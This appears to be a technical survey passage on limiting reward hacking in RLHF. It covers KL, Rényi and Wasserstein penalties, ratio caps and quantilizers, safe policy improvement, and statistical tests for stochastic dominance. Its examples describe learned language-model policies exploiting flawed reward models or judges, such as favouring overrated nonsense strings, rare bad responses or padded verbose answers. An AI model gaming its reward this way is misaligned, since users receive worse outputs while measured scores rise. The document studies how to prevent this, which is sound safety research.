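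Requiring dominance on the proxy would not prevent it. The construction makes every response above the threshold more likely and every response below it less likely, so the resulting policy dominates the reference policy in proxy reward.

With light tails, a limit on KL does limit the mean, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues find a similar difference between light and heavy tails, under somewhat stronger assumptions, when they drop the KL penalty and keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold.

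Whether the proxy's error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In one counterexample, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with variance 4 inside it. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for high scores moves the average true reward towards zero.

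The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL exist, which is weaker than showing that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They consider failure more likely when the designer holds the divergence at a fixed value. (With a truly heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite, so the penalised objective has no optimum.)

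They also measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random words and word fragments and, for Starling, 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is a very poor way to exploit the reward model.

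These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those models but can't rule it out, since the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. They also don't show that KL penalties work. Other researchers have seen true performance fall during training on learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues attribute this fall to errors that depend on the true reward.

The main later work replaces KL with a penalty that reacts more strongly to large probability ratios. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α,

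D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y))^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the log of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. In the example with a mean of 22, moving the threshold from 10,000 to a million cuts the KL divergence by a factor of 70 but leaves the order-2 divergence at about 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence, for any order above 1, also limits the gain in average proxy reward. Their theorem requires the chance that the proxy reward exceeds x to shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scaling, for some positive θ. This condition allows many heavy tails but not the 1/x² tail in the example.

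The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. To create heavy tails, the size of each proxy score was raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and its sign was kept. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger "gold" reward model first rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi divergence penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. All runs used the same penalty weight, and the Rényi divergence never falls as its order increases, so a stronger penalty may explain part of the difference. The transformation preserves the ranking of the scores, so a first-order dominance check on the proxy would give the same result for the original scores and the transformed scores that caused the collapse.

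In a second experiment, a policy was trained to find strings of text fragments, often nonsensical, that a reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, that model's score kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. With stochastic dominance of order 2 or 4, both scores rose and then levelled off.

### Capping the probability ratio

A limit on the largest probability ratio protects against harms that nobody has measured. If π(y) ≤ Cπ_ref(y) for every response, then for any non-negative cost c,

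E_π[c(y)] = Σ π(y)c(y) ≤ C Σ π_ref(y)c(y) = C E_ref[c(y)].

If C is 10, a disaster that the reference policy causes once in a million responses can happen at most ten times in a million under the learned policy. The designer doesn't need to know what the disaster is or have a model that scores it.

The table applies the same limit, log 10 or about 2.3, to three divergences and gives the highest possible rate of that one-in-a-million disaster.

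| Divergence limited to 2.3 | Highest possible disaster rate |
|---|---|
| KL | About 20% |
| Rényi, order 2 | About 0.3% |
| Rényi, infinite order (a ratio cap of 10) | 0.001% |

The quantilizer is the best-known method built on such a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's work on it. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to how often the reference policy takes them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. The ratio of the quantilizer's probability to the reference policy's is zero for actions below the cutoff and highest for those above it, so a quantilizer also dominates the reference policy on the proxy.

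*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes Taylor's guarantee for a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions. If the proxy omits only harms, and the reference policy's average hidden harm is at most k, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. Suppose k is 0.1 and the proxy averages 5 over all the reference policy's actions, 8 over the top tenth and 9 over the top hundredth. The guaranteed reward is then 4.9 for copying the reference policy, 7 for choosing from the top tenth and −1 for choosing from the top hundredth. When the hidden harms have no upper limit, no other policy with the same largest ratio of its action probabilities to the reference policy's has a better worst case.

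The guarantee fails if the proxy can also leave out unlimited benefits. The reference policy's hidden harms and benefits may then cancel on average, while the quantilizer keeps the harmful actions and drops the beneficial ones.

Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the best human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy. The strictest quantilizer was substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop than a policy that imitated all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that policy at driving a car and playing pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The trained networks only approximated the quantilizer, so they didn't necessarily stay within the cap.

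Best-of-N sampling caps the ratio of a response's new probability to its probability under the reference policy, without training. A response can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so the ratio is at most N. A KL penalty also implies a cap when rewards are bounded, but it is often too loose to be useful. If rewards span 10β, where β is the penalty coefficient, the ratio can reach e¹⁰, about 22,000.

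*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies a simple model of this problem, in which an automated judge overrates a few rare bad responses. If the reference policy gives such responses 0.1% of the time and the judge scores them 10β higher than the good ones, the KL optimum gives them 96% of the time. A random sample of 100 responses from the reference policy would contain no bad ones about 90% of the time, so ordinary testing would probably miss the judge's error. With a cap of 10, the learned policy could give bad responses at most 1% of the time.

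The cap also limits how much a reward model's average error can grow under a new policy. Absolute error is non-negative, so if it averages 0.1 on the reference policy's responses, it averages at most 1 under a policy with a ratio cap of 10.

Caps are hard to enforce during training because ratios multiply along a response. If each word can become up to 1.1 times as likely, a response of a hundred words can become almost 14,000 times as likely. PPO, the usual algorithm, clips probability ratios, but He, Qu and colleagues point out in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that these ratios compare the new policy with the current one, not with the original model. Small changes can therefore add up over many updates, as tolerances do when the reference moves. A small KL divergence does not imply a cap either, so *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple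 Reference Models* has to assume separately that ratios stay bounded near the reference policy.

### Measuring distance by meaning

A KL penalty ignores how close words are in meaning. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model describing a picture of a small cat. The reference policy favors "cat", one learned policy favors "kitten" and another favors "table". Measures that compare only the probabilities of identical words do not count "kitten" as the smaller change.

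Their method uses a Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost in an optimal transport problem. The cost of matching two words is the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model. At each step of a response, the method computes a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance and turns it into a penalty on the chosen word. The computation includes only the most probable words and their near neighbors, so training takes 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

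On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the results to those of KL training in 61% of comparisons for summaries and 62% for dialogue. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it preferred them in 53%. In code generation, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 8.3% to 8.8%. The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training, so in practice they mostly penalise the same changes.

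An exact Wasserstein penalty on whole responses also produces dominance on the optimised reward. The optimal policy moves each reference response to the one that maximises reward minus β times the distance between them. Leaving a response unchanged incurs no penalty, so a response moves only to one with at least as high a reward. This gives a coupling that pairs every reference outcome with one at least as good, which proves dominance. Na and colleagues' method smooths the distance and applies it word by word, so the proof doesn't cover it.

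Semantic closeness does not guarantee safety either. A limit on the distance bounds the increase in any harm that changes gradually as the embedding changes. But "milligrams" and "grams" may have similar embeddings, and swapping them in drug dosing advice could be fatal.

### Choosing one or combining them

A KL penalty is the natural choice when the reward is reliable near the reference policy and the designer wants to keep abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The penalty may be unnecessary if the reward model's estimates for unfamiliar responses are deliberately set low enough. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such estimates did not need the penalty, whereas policies trained on the ordinary proxy reward did much better with it.

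Dominance is more useful for an outcome that training doesn't optimise, such as a cost, and for checking the policy that training produced. It needs a score that reflects the harm. When no such score exists and the reference policy rarely causes harm, a ratio cap offers more protection, although the cap must be small. A cap of 1,000 would still let the probability of a disaster rise from one in a million to one in a thousand.

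These restrictions are compatible, because a copy of the reference policy satisfies all of them. RAD already combines a KL penalty with a constraint based on dominance in cost. A designer who prefers not to train could use best-of-16 sampling on helpfulness. The resulting policy dominates the reference policy in measured helpfulness, and no harm can become more than 16 times as frequent as under the reference policy. Its measured costs could still get worse within that limit, so the designer would have to compare its cost distribution with the reference policy's separately.

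## Certifying improvement from limited data

Training can produce a policy that looks better than the reference policy only because of luck in the data. Safe policy improvement asks for evidence before the new policy takes over. Its usual requirement is

P(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_ref) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ is a policy's expected return, ζ is a loss that the designer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The probability is over datasets. If many designers each collected their own data and applied the same method, at most a share δ of them would get a policy that falls short of the reference by more than ζ. A method that finds no convincing improvement can return the reference policy, which always meets the requirement.

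### Improving the average

Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Their method learns a policy from one part of the data and tests it on the rest, adopting it only if a lower confidence bound on its expected return exceeds the reference policy's return. Because the data come from the reference policy, the method gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. This requires no model of the environment. However, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of a run. In their comparison on a small grid world, the method was nearly always safe, but its policies performed well below the optimum.

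Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the reference, comparing the two policies within each possible environment. The best policy under this criterion may have to act at random. If one change gains a point in the first possible environment and nothing in the second, and another change does the opposite, neither guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees half a point on average. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so they offer an approximate algorithm that treats the effects of the reference's actions as known. Laroche and colleagues object that this removes all protection when the reference takes every action at least some of the time.

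Their own method, baseline bootstrapping, uses a minimum count N. If the data contain an action fewer than N times in some state, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the reference does. It gives the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value. (Simão and colleagues later extended the method to references known only from data.)

Laroche and colleagues tested bootstrapping on 100,000 random datasets from a grid of 25 squares, where the reference's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the reference on average but sometimes learned a disastrous policy, because an action with only one or two records happened to turn out well. With bootstrapping, even the average over the worst 1% of runs was no lower than the reference's return, except with a low N and very small datasets.

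Their theorem promises far less than this. It sets the tolerated loss at

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √((2/N) log(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)) − (estimated gain),

where V_max is the largest possible return, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. For the grid, with γ = 0.95, N = 20 and 95% confidence, the first term is 128 times the largest possible return. Reducing it to a tenth of that return would mean setting N to about 33 million, and the new policy would then copy the reference for every action with fewer records than that. The evidence that bootstrapping is safe at practical values of N is therefore experimental.

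### Unlucky datasets and unlucky episodes

Laroche and colleagues call their average over the worst 1% of runs a CVaR, which can mislead readers. Each run trains a policy on a new dataset and records its expected return, so the figure measures how policies trained on unlucky datasets perform on average, not how a deployed policy performs in its worst 1% of episodes.

The two can be very different. Suppose that for 99% of datasets, one learning method returns a policy that always earns 10, and for the rest it returns a policy that always earns 0. Another method returns a single policy for every dataset, and that policy earns 12 in 99% of episodes and −188 in the rest, for a mean of 10.

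| Learning method | Average over the unluckiest 1% of datasets | Average over the unluckiest 1% of episodes, on a typical dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes learns a bad policy | 0 | 10 |
| Always learns the same risky policy | 10 | −188 |

Safe policy improvement addresses the first problem, which more data usually reduces. The second remains even with more data, because the estimate of the mean is already right. A designer who cares about bad episodes has to include the return distribution in the requirement.

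Laroche and colleagues also used a helicopter simulation and reported the average return over the worst 10% of 300 runs (the CVaR). Even the fixed reference policy had a CVaR below its mean, because they could only estimate each policy's return. The learned policies' CVaRs therefore reflect both unlucky datasets and measurement error.

### Newer ways to limit the change

Recent methods also fall back on the reference policy, but under different conditions. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study a choice between two treatments. Their method finds the policy with the best estimated results and others that are nearly as good. When these policies disagree about a person, it can abstain and use the reference policy instead. A bonus for abstaining controls how often this happens, and Sawarni and colleagues try five bonuses, which gives five candidate policies.

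Each candidate takes a test on held-out data. It passes if

D − zσ/√n > 0,

where D is its estimated gain over the reference, σ is the standard deviation of the gain across records, and n is the number of held-out records. With one candidate and a 5% chance of error, z is 1.645. With five candidates, each gets a 1% chance of error and z rises to 2.33, so the same gain needs about twice as much data to pass.

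In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the reference at most 5% of the time. With at least 1,000 records, it found improvements more often than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement. With 500 or fewer records, the method did better when it skipped abstention and just tested the policy with the best estimate.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines bootstrapping with a shield, a list of permitted actions for each state. The method uses the records to put a range around each transition probability. It then finds the highest chance, within those ranges, that an action leads to an unsafe state before the goal, assuming the safest possible play afterwards. If that chance is too high, the shield removes the action from both the reference and the learned policy.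 The designer has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

The largest test was a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. Average performance over the worst 10 of 1,000 datasets with the shield was better than average performance over all datasets without it. This result is again about unlucky datasets, but the shield also limits bad episodes, since a policy enters unsafe states during an episode. However, the limit applies to each step separately, so a policy that takes a 1% risk at each of 50 steps enters an unsafe state about 40% of the time, even if each action is permissible on its own.

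Conformal policy control, the method with which Prinster and colleagues decide how aggressively an untested policy may act, limits the policy's probabilities instead. It blends the cautious policy π₀ with the new policy π by setting

π_β(a|x) proportional to min(π(a|x), βπ₀(a|x)).

Suppose the cautious policy takes a safe action 90% of the time and a risky one 10% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. At β = 1, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.1 for each action. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives a blended policy that takes each action half the time, so it is five times as likely as the cautious policy to take the risky one. If the risky action breaks a rule in 20% of cases, the rate of violations rises from 2% to 10%. β is therefore not a cap on how many times more likely an action can become, so it does not bound every unmeasured harm as such a cap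 would.

The method chooses β with data from the cautious policy. It starts with a small value and raises it as long as

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max B ≤ α,

where ℓᵢ is the loss in record i, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the user's tolerance. The weights wᵢ correct for the difference between the policies. The last term treats the next, unseen case as a total loss, so 99 equally weighted records without a violation count as a rate of 1%.

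Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much β can change when one record changes. This expectation averages over calibration datasets as well as cases, so a tolerance of 10% would allow a method whose violation rate is 5% on nine datasets out of ten and 55% on the other.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task. Without the control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances somewhat above 60% produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

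A designer can apply the method to one point of the outcome distribution by counting any score at or below a threshold as a loss of 1, but dominance requires a comparison at every threshold.

### A distribution from old records

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate a new policy's whole return distribution without running it. Each recorded run i has a return Gᵢ and a weight ρᵢ, which is the product over its steps of the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The estimated distribution function is

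F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1(Gᵢ ≤ t).

Suppose the old policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and the new one chooses A 80% of the time. A run with A gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a run with B gets 0.4. If two runs with A returned 2 and 6, and two with B returned 4 and 8, the estimated probability of a return of at most 2 is 0.4. It rises to 0.5 at 4, 0.9 at 6 and 1 at 8. With three runs of A and one of B, the weights would add up to 5.2 instead of 4, and the estimate would reach 1.3, which is impossible for a probability, even though the estimates are right on average over datasets.

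Chandak and colleagues build a confidence band by picking several thresholds and calculating a confidence interval for F at each one, dividing the permitted chance of error, δ, among the intervals. A distribution function never falls as the threshold rises, so each lower limit also holds at all higher thresholds, and each upper limit at all lower ones. The true function lies within the resulting band at every threshold with probability at least 1 − δ.

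A single band bounds every summary of the distribution at once. The CDF along the band's upper edge puts the most probability on low returns, so its mean, quantiles and CVaR are lower bounds on the true values. In tests that included a diabetes simulator, bounding the variance and CVaR took more data than bounding the median, because the variance and CVaR depend on the tails.

The method requires the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have a reasonable chance of taking any action that the new one might take. Long runs are a more serious obstacle, and a language model's response can have hundreds of steps. If the old policy chooses between two actions at random and the new one prefers one of them 90% of the time, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. After 20 steps it is about 20,000, which by a common rule of thumb means that 20,000 recorded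 runs provide about as much information as one run of the new policy.

The band's guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same. If the designer knows that a change can move the distribution function by at most ε at any threshold, widening the band by ε on each side restores the guarantee. In a simulated recommender system whose users' interests drifted quickly, bands that did not account for the drift were badly wrong.

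### An acceptance rule for dominance

Fresh episodes avoid the weights altogether, and engineers can easily generate them with a language model or a simulator. For n independent episodes from one policy, the bound that Balashankar and colleagues apply to ranks, known as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a band of half-width ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) around the observed distribution function. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.043. A designer can then accept the new policy if its upper band lies on or below the reference's lower band at every threshold:

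F̂(t) + ε ≤ Ĝ(t) − ε.

With 1,000 episodes per policy, the observed gap has to be at least 8.6 percentage points. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's returns and 10% of the new policy's are at or below some threshold. The bands then run from 15.7% to 24.3% for the reference and from 5.7% to 14.3% for the new policy. They don't overlap, so the new policy passes at that threshold. If 13% of the new policy's returns were at or below the threshold, the bands would overlap and it would fail.

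The rule wrongly accepts a policy at most 5% of the time. A wrong acceptance requires either the new policy's true function to rise above its band or the reference's to fall below its band, and each happens at most 2.5% of the time. This bound holds even if the two policies answer the same prompts, provided the prompts are an independent random sample.

For continuous returns, however, the rule cannot pass at every threshold. The gap is zero below the lowest observed return, where both functions equal 0, and above the highest, where both equal 1. Suppose the returns of both policies are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for the reference and 1 for the new policy. The new policy dominates by a wide margin, but the true gap exceeds 8.6 points only between returns of about −1.3 and 2.3. The reference's worst 10% of outcomes fall below about −1.3, so the rule is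 unlikely to certify anything about them.

No policy could do much better, because F̂ can't be negative. With 1,000 episodes, a threshold can pass only if at least 8.6% of the reference's returns are at or below it. The table shows how this limit falls as the sample grows.

| Episodes per policy | Half-width of each 95% band | Smallest reference share at which the rule can pass | Highest plausible disaster rate after no disasters |
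|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.43 points | 0.86% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.27% | 0.0003% |

The last column uses a simpler test for a single event the designer defined in advance. If the true disaster rate were 0.3%, 1,000 episodes would still pass without a disaster about 5% of the time. This test is much sharper than the band because it makes only one comparison, but it is still weak for rare events. If the reference causes a disaster once in a thousand episodes, showing that the new policy is no worse takes about 3,000 episodes without a disaster, even when the designer knows the reference's rate exactly.

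### What to do about the tails

A better test can't remove the problem at the extremes. Berger proved in 1988 that a test that accepts any non-dominating distribution at most 5% of the time is no better at recognising dominance than ignoring the data and accepting at random 5% of the time. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) explains this result.

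To see why, take a policy that dominates the reference and change it so that, with a tiny probability η, it earns less than the reference ever does. The changed policy doesn't dominate, so the test may accept it at most 5% of the time. But with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, a sample of n episodes contains none of the new outcomes and looks just like a sample from the original policy. The test can therefore accept the original at most 5%/(1 − η)ⁿ of the time. Since η can be arbitrarily small, that limit is 5%. The argument needs returns that could fall below anything the reference earns. On a scale from one to five stars, the rule has only four thresholds to check and can pass at all of them.

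Many published tests, like the earlier tests of conditional dominance, avoid the difficulty by assuming dominance and looking for evidence against it. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues call it simply wrong to treat failing to find such evidence as a guarantee of dominance. A designer who wants to certify dominance has to assume instead that it does not hold, and then weaken the claim of dominance enough for data to support it.

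One way to certify improvement from limited data is to leave out the extremes. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) takes non-dominance as the null hypothesis and tests for strict dominance over a limited range, in a study of poverty in Australia. This works well for poverty, where the study can concentrate on incomes around plausible poverty lines, but it is less suitable for a designer worried about disasters, since the outcomes outside the range may be the ones that matter.

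A designer can still check the whole range by allowing small violations of dominance. If the requirement is relaxed to F(t) ≤ G(t) + τ, the rule becomes F̂(t) + ε ≤ Ĝ(t) − ε + τ. At the extremes, the two observed functions are equal, so τ must be at least 2ε. With 1,000 episodes, the smallest usable tolerance is 8.6 percentage points, which would let a disaster rate rise from 1% to 9.6%.

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues propose limiting the share of quantiles at which the new policy has a lower return than the old one. Unlike the area ratio in almost stochastic dominance, this share doesn't change when the returns are rescaled in a way that keeps their order. It can be large even when the mean improves. If the old returns are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new ones with mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5, the new policy has lower returns at the lowest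 25% of quantiles. A 5% limit on this share would still allow a loss of any size in the worst 5% of outcomes.

A CVaR test does count the size of losses, but it needs a known lowest return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, and the new policy earned exactly 50 in all 1,000 episodes. The band allows up to 4.3% of its returns to be 0, so the lower bound on its average over the worst 10% is

(4.3 × 0 + 5.7 × 50) / 10 = 28.5.

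The learned policy passes if the lower bound on its CVaR is at least as high as the upper bound on the reference policy's CVaR. For the worst 1% of returns, the lower bound is 0, because all of those returns could be 0 within the band. A CVaR test can therefore cover the tail as a whole with a moderate sample, but testing the most extreme part requires a larger sample or a higher minimum return.

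### Testing more than once

The acceptance rule assumes that the designer fixes the sample size in advance. An engineer who checks after every hundred episodes and stops at the first pass gives the policy many chances to pass by luck. In *Betting on Bets*, Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) simulated continuous monitoring of three standard tests that assume dominance and look for violations. All three rejected true dominance more often than their stated error rate.

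Their replacement works like a series of bets. We can use it as an alarm after deployment by assuming that the new policy dominates and betting against it. Start with one dollar and pick a threshold z. After each pair of episodes, multiply the money by

1 + λ[1(X ≤ z) − 1(Y ≤ z)],

where X is the new policy's return, Y is the reference's, and λ is the share of the money at stake. With λ = 0.5, the money grows by half when only the new policy falls to z or below, and halves when only the reference does. If the new policy dominates, the bet can't make money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The engineer can look as often as they like and raise the alarm at $20. Spreading the money over many thresholds tests the whole distribution.

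Arnold and colleagues prove that, with suitable bets, the test eventually detects any violation of first-order dominance. The detection time depends on how often the violation shows up, so the test may detect rare disasters only after several have happened.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same train-then-test approach to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, preceded RAD and shares some of its authors. Like Safe RLHF, it maximises helpfulness subject to a limit τ on average cost. During training, it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the model aims for a stricter target than it needs. The finished model then responds to held-out prompts, and it passes if

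c̄ + t·s/√m ≤ τ,

where c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m observed costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 20 and a 10% chance of error, the observed mean has to be about 0.4 points below the limit. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can keep the old model.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 30 times, each time on a resampled dataset of 1,000 examples, with τ = 0 and a permitted failure rate of 10%. All 30 models passed the test, and all were safe by this standard on a larger set of held-out data. Thirty successes barely support the claimed 10% limit, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. They also provide little evidence of how well the test works, since there were no unsafe models for it to reject.

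A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and stricter limits, with one training run for each method and limit.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The extra caution didn't make the Llama model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time.

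The guarantee covers only the average cost, and it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Rare disasters can break this assumption. Suppose a model's responses each have a cost of −1, except for one in 2,000 that has a cost of 5,000. The true average is about 1.5, so the model is unsafe. It still passes if the test sample contains no disaster, which happens 13.5% of the time with 4,000 responses, more than the permitted 10%. A cost model may never give such extreme scores, but real harms can be this uneven. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts continue to resemble the test prompts.

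The fixed limit is another weakness. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses, so the zero of their cost scale, and therefore a limit of 0, has no fixed meaning. Testing the difference between the new model's cost and the reference's on the same prompts would remove this problem. HC-RLHF would then test for improvement over the reference, though still only on average.

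To certify dominance in cost, the designer can reverse the acceptance rule and require the new model's lower band to lie on or above the reference's upper band. With about 74,000 responses from each model, the rule could certify dominance even at cost thresholds that the reference exceeds only 1% of the time. Scoring that many responses is practical with a cost model but not with human raters.

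## When the measured reward is not the real goal

A designer who certifies dominance with a reward model or cost model has shown that the learned policy dominates the reference policy on that model's scores. Whether people are better off depends on how those scores relate to the true reward. The guarantee still holds under some errors in the scores, but other errors can make it worthless.

### Errors of scale and errors of order

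First-order dominance doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the true reward is T = g(S), where S is the score and g is a non-decreasing function. For any non-decreasing utility u, u(g(s)) is also non-decreasing in s. A policy that dominates the reference policy in score therefore has at least as high an expected value of u(g(S)) for every such u, so it also dominates in true reward. If g is strictly increasing, the converse holds too.

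The designer therefore doesn't need to know g. A requirement on the average, however, can accept a policy that lowers the true reward. Suppose three responses are truly worth 1, 2 and 3, but a reward model scores them 1, 2 and 10. The reference policy always gives the second response, and a new policy gives the third 20% of the time and the first otherwise. The new policy's mean score is 2.8, compared with 2 for the reference, but its mean true reward is only 1.4. The new policy fails first-order dominance on either scale, because 80% of its responses are worse than the one the reference always gives.

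Second-order dominance tolerates fewer errors in the reward scale than first-order dominance does. It carries over to the true reward if g is concave as well as non-decreasing, so that each further point of score adds no more true reward than the one before. It can fail when the scores understate how good the best responses are. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 stand for true rewards of 1, 2 and 10, a policy that always scores 2 second-order dominates an even gamble between 1 and 3, but the gamble has the higher mean true reward, 5.5 compared with 2.

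A policy can meet any of these requirements and still get worse if the reward model ranks answers in the wrong order. If the model scores a harmful answer above a harmless one, a policy can replace the harmless answer with the harmful one every time and still dominate the reference policy. Ties are also dangerous, because a policy can switch from a correct answer to a subtly wrong one with the same score without changing its score distribution.

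A limit on the size of the errors restores a weaker guarantee. If every score is within ε of the true reward and the learned policy dominates in score, then

P(T_new ≤ t) ≤ P(S_new ≤ t + ε) ≤ P(S_ref ≤ t + ε) ≤ P(T_ref ≤ t + 2ε).

The middle step uses dominance, and the other two use the limit on the errors. Every quantile of the learned policy's true reward is therefore at most 2ε below the same quantile for the reference policy, however hard training optimises the score. But ε is the largest error on any response, and designers usually know only the average error on ordinary ones. Mroueh uses the same kind of limit to bound the true reward from best-of-N sampling. For N = 10, an error of up to ε can change the average gain by about 1.4ε.

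### When dominance carries over to the true reward

A score rarely determines the true reward exactly, since two answers that both score 2 can differ in quality. Let H(t|s) be the probability that the true reward exceeds t when the score is s. Dominance in the score implies dominance in the true reward under two conditions:

- Stability: H(t|s) is the same under the learned policy and the reference policy.
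- Monotonicity: for every t, H(t|s) never falls as s rises.

To prove this, fix a threshold t. Averaging over the scores gives

P(T_new > t) = E[H(t|S_new)] ≥ E[H(t|S_ref)] = P(T_ref > t).

H is the same for both policies by stability. For each t, monotonicity means that H(t|s) never decreases as the score s rises, so its expectation is at least as high under the learned policy, which dominates the reference policy in score. This holds at every t, so the learned policy also dominates in true reward.

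For example, suppose answers that score 1, 2 and 3 are correct 20%, 50% and 90% of the time under both policies. If the reference gets each score equally often and the learned policy gets 2 half the time and 3 the other half, accuracy rises from 53% to 70%.

Stability can be one-sided. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), a paper on medical trials, gives a version that requires only that the true outcome at each score be at least as good under the new treatment. This adds one more inequality to the proof, in the same direction.

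Monotonicity is harder to relax. If H(t|s) is lower at a score of 3 than at a score of 2, a policy that turns the reference policy's 2s into 3s dominates it in score, but its real outcome clears the threshold t less often.

A policy that dominates another in score also has at least as high a mean true reward if the average true reward at each score is the same under both policies and rises with the score. A higher mean score would not guarantee this, as the example with scores of 1, 2 and 10 shows. Comparing whole distributions is therefore useful even to a designer who cares only about the average true reward but doesn't trust the scale of the scores.

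### Why optimisation breaks stability

Designers usually check a reward model on responses from the reference policy or a similar one. Longer answers may tend to be more thorough there, so a reward model that favors length looks accurate. Training then favors whatever raises the score most easily, and padding an answer is easier than improving it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a common result in which a team compares two configurations with a language model as the judge, deploys the winner, and finds that users hate it because the judge was rewarding verbosity.

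Suppose thorough answers are worth 2 and padded answers are worth 0.5, but both score 2 on the measured reward. Among the reference policy's answers that score 2, 90% are thorough, so they are worth 1.85 on average. After training, only 30% of the answers that score 2 are thorough, so the average falls to 0.95. Answers that score 1 are worth 1. A learned policy that always scores 2 then dominates an older policy that always scores 1 on the measured reward, even though its answers are worth slightly less on average.

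Landesberg and Narayan stress that a judge's scores can lose their meaning even when the prompts stay the same, because the new policy answers in a different style.

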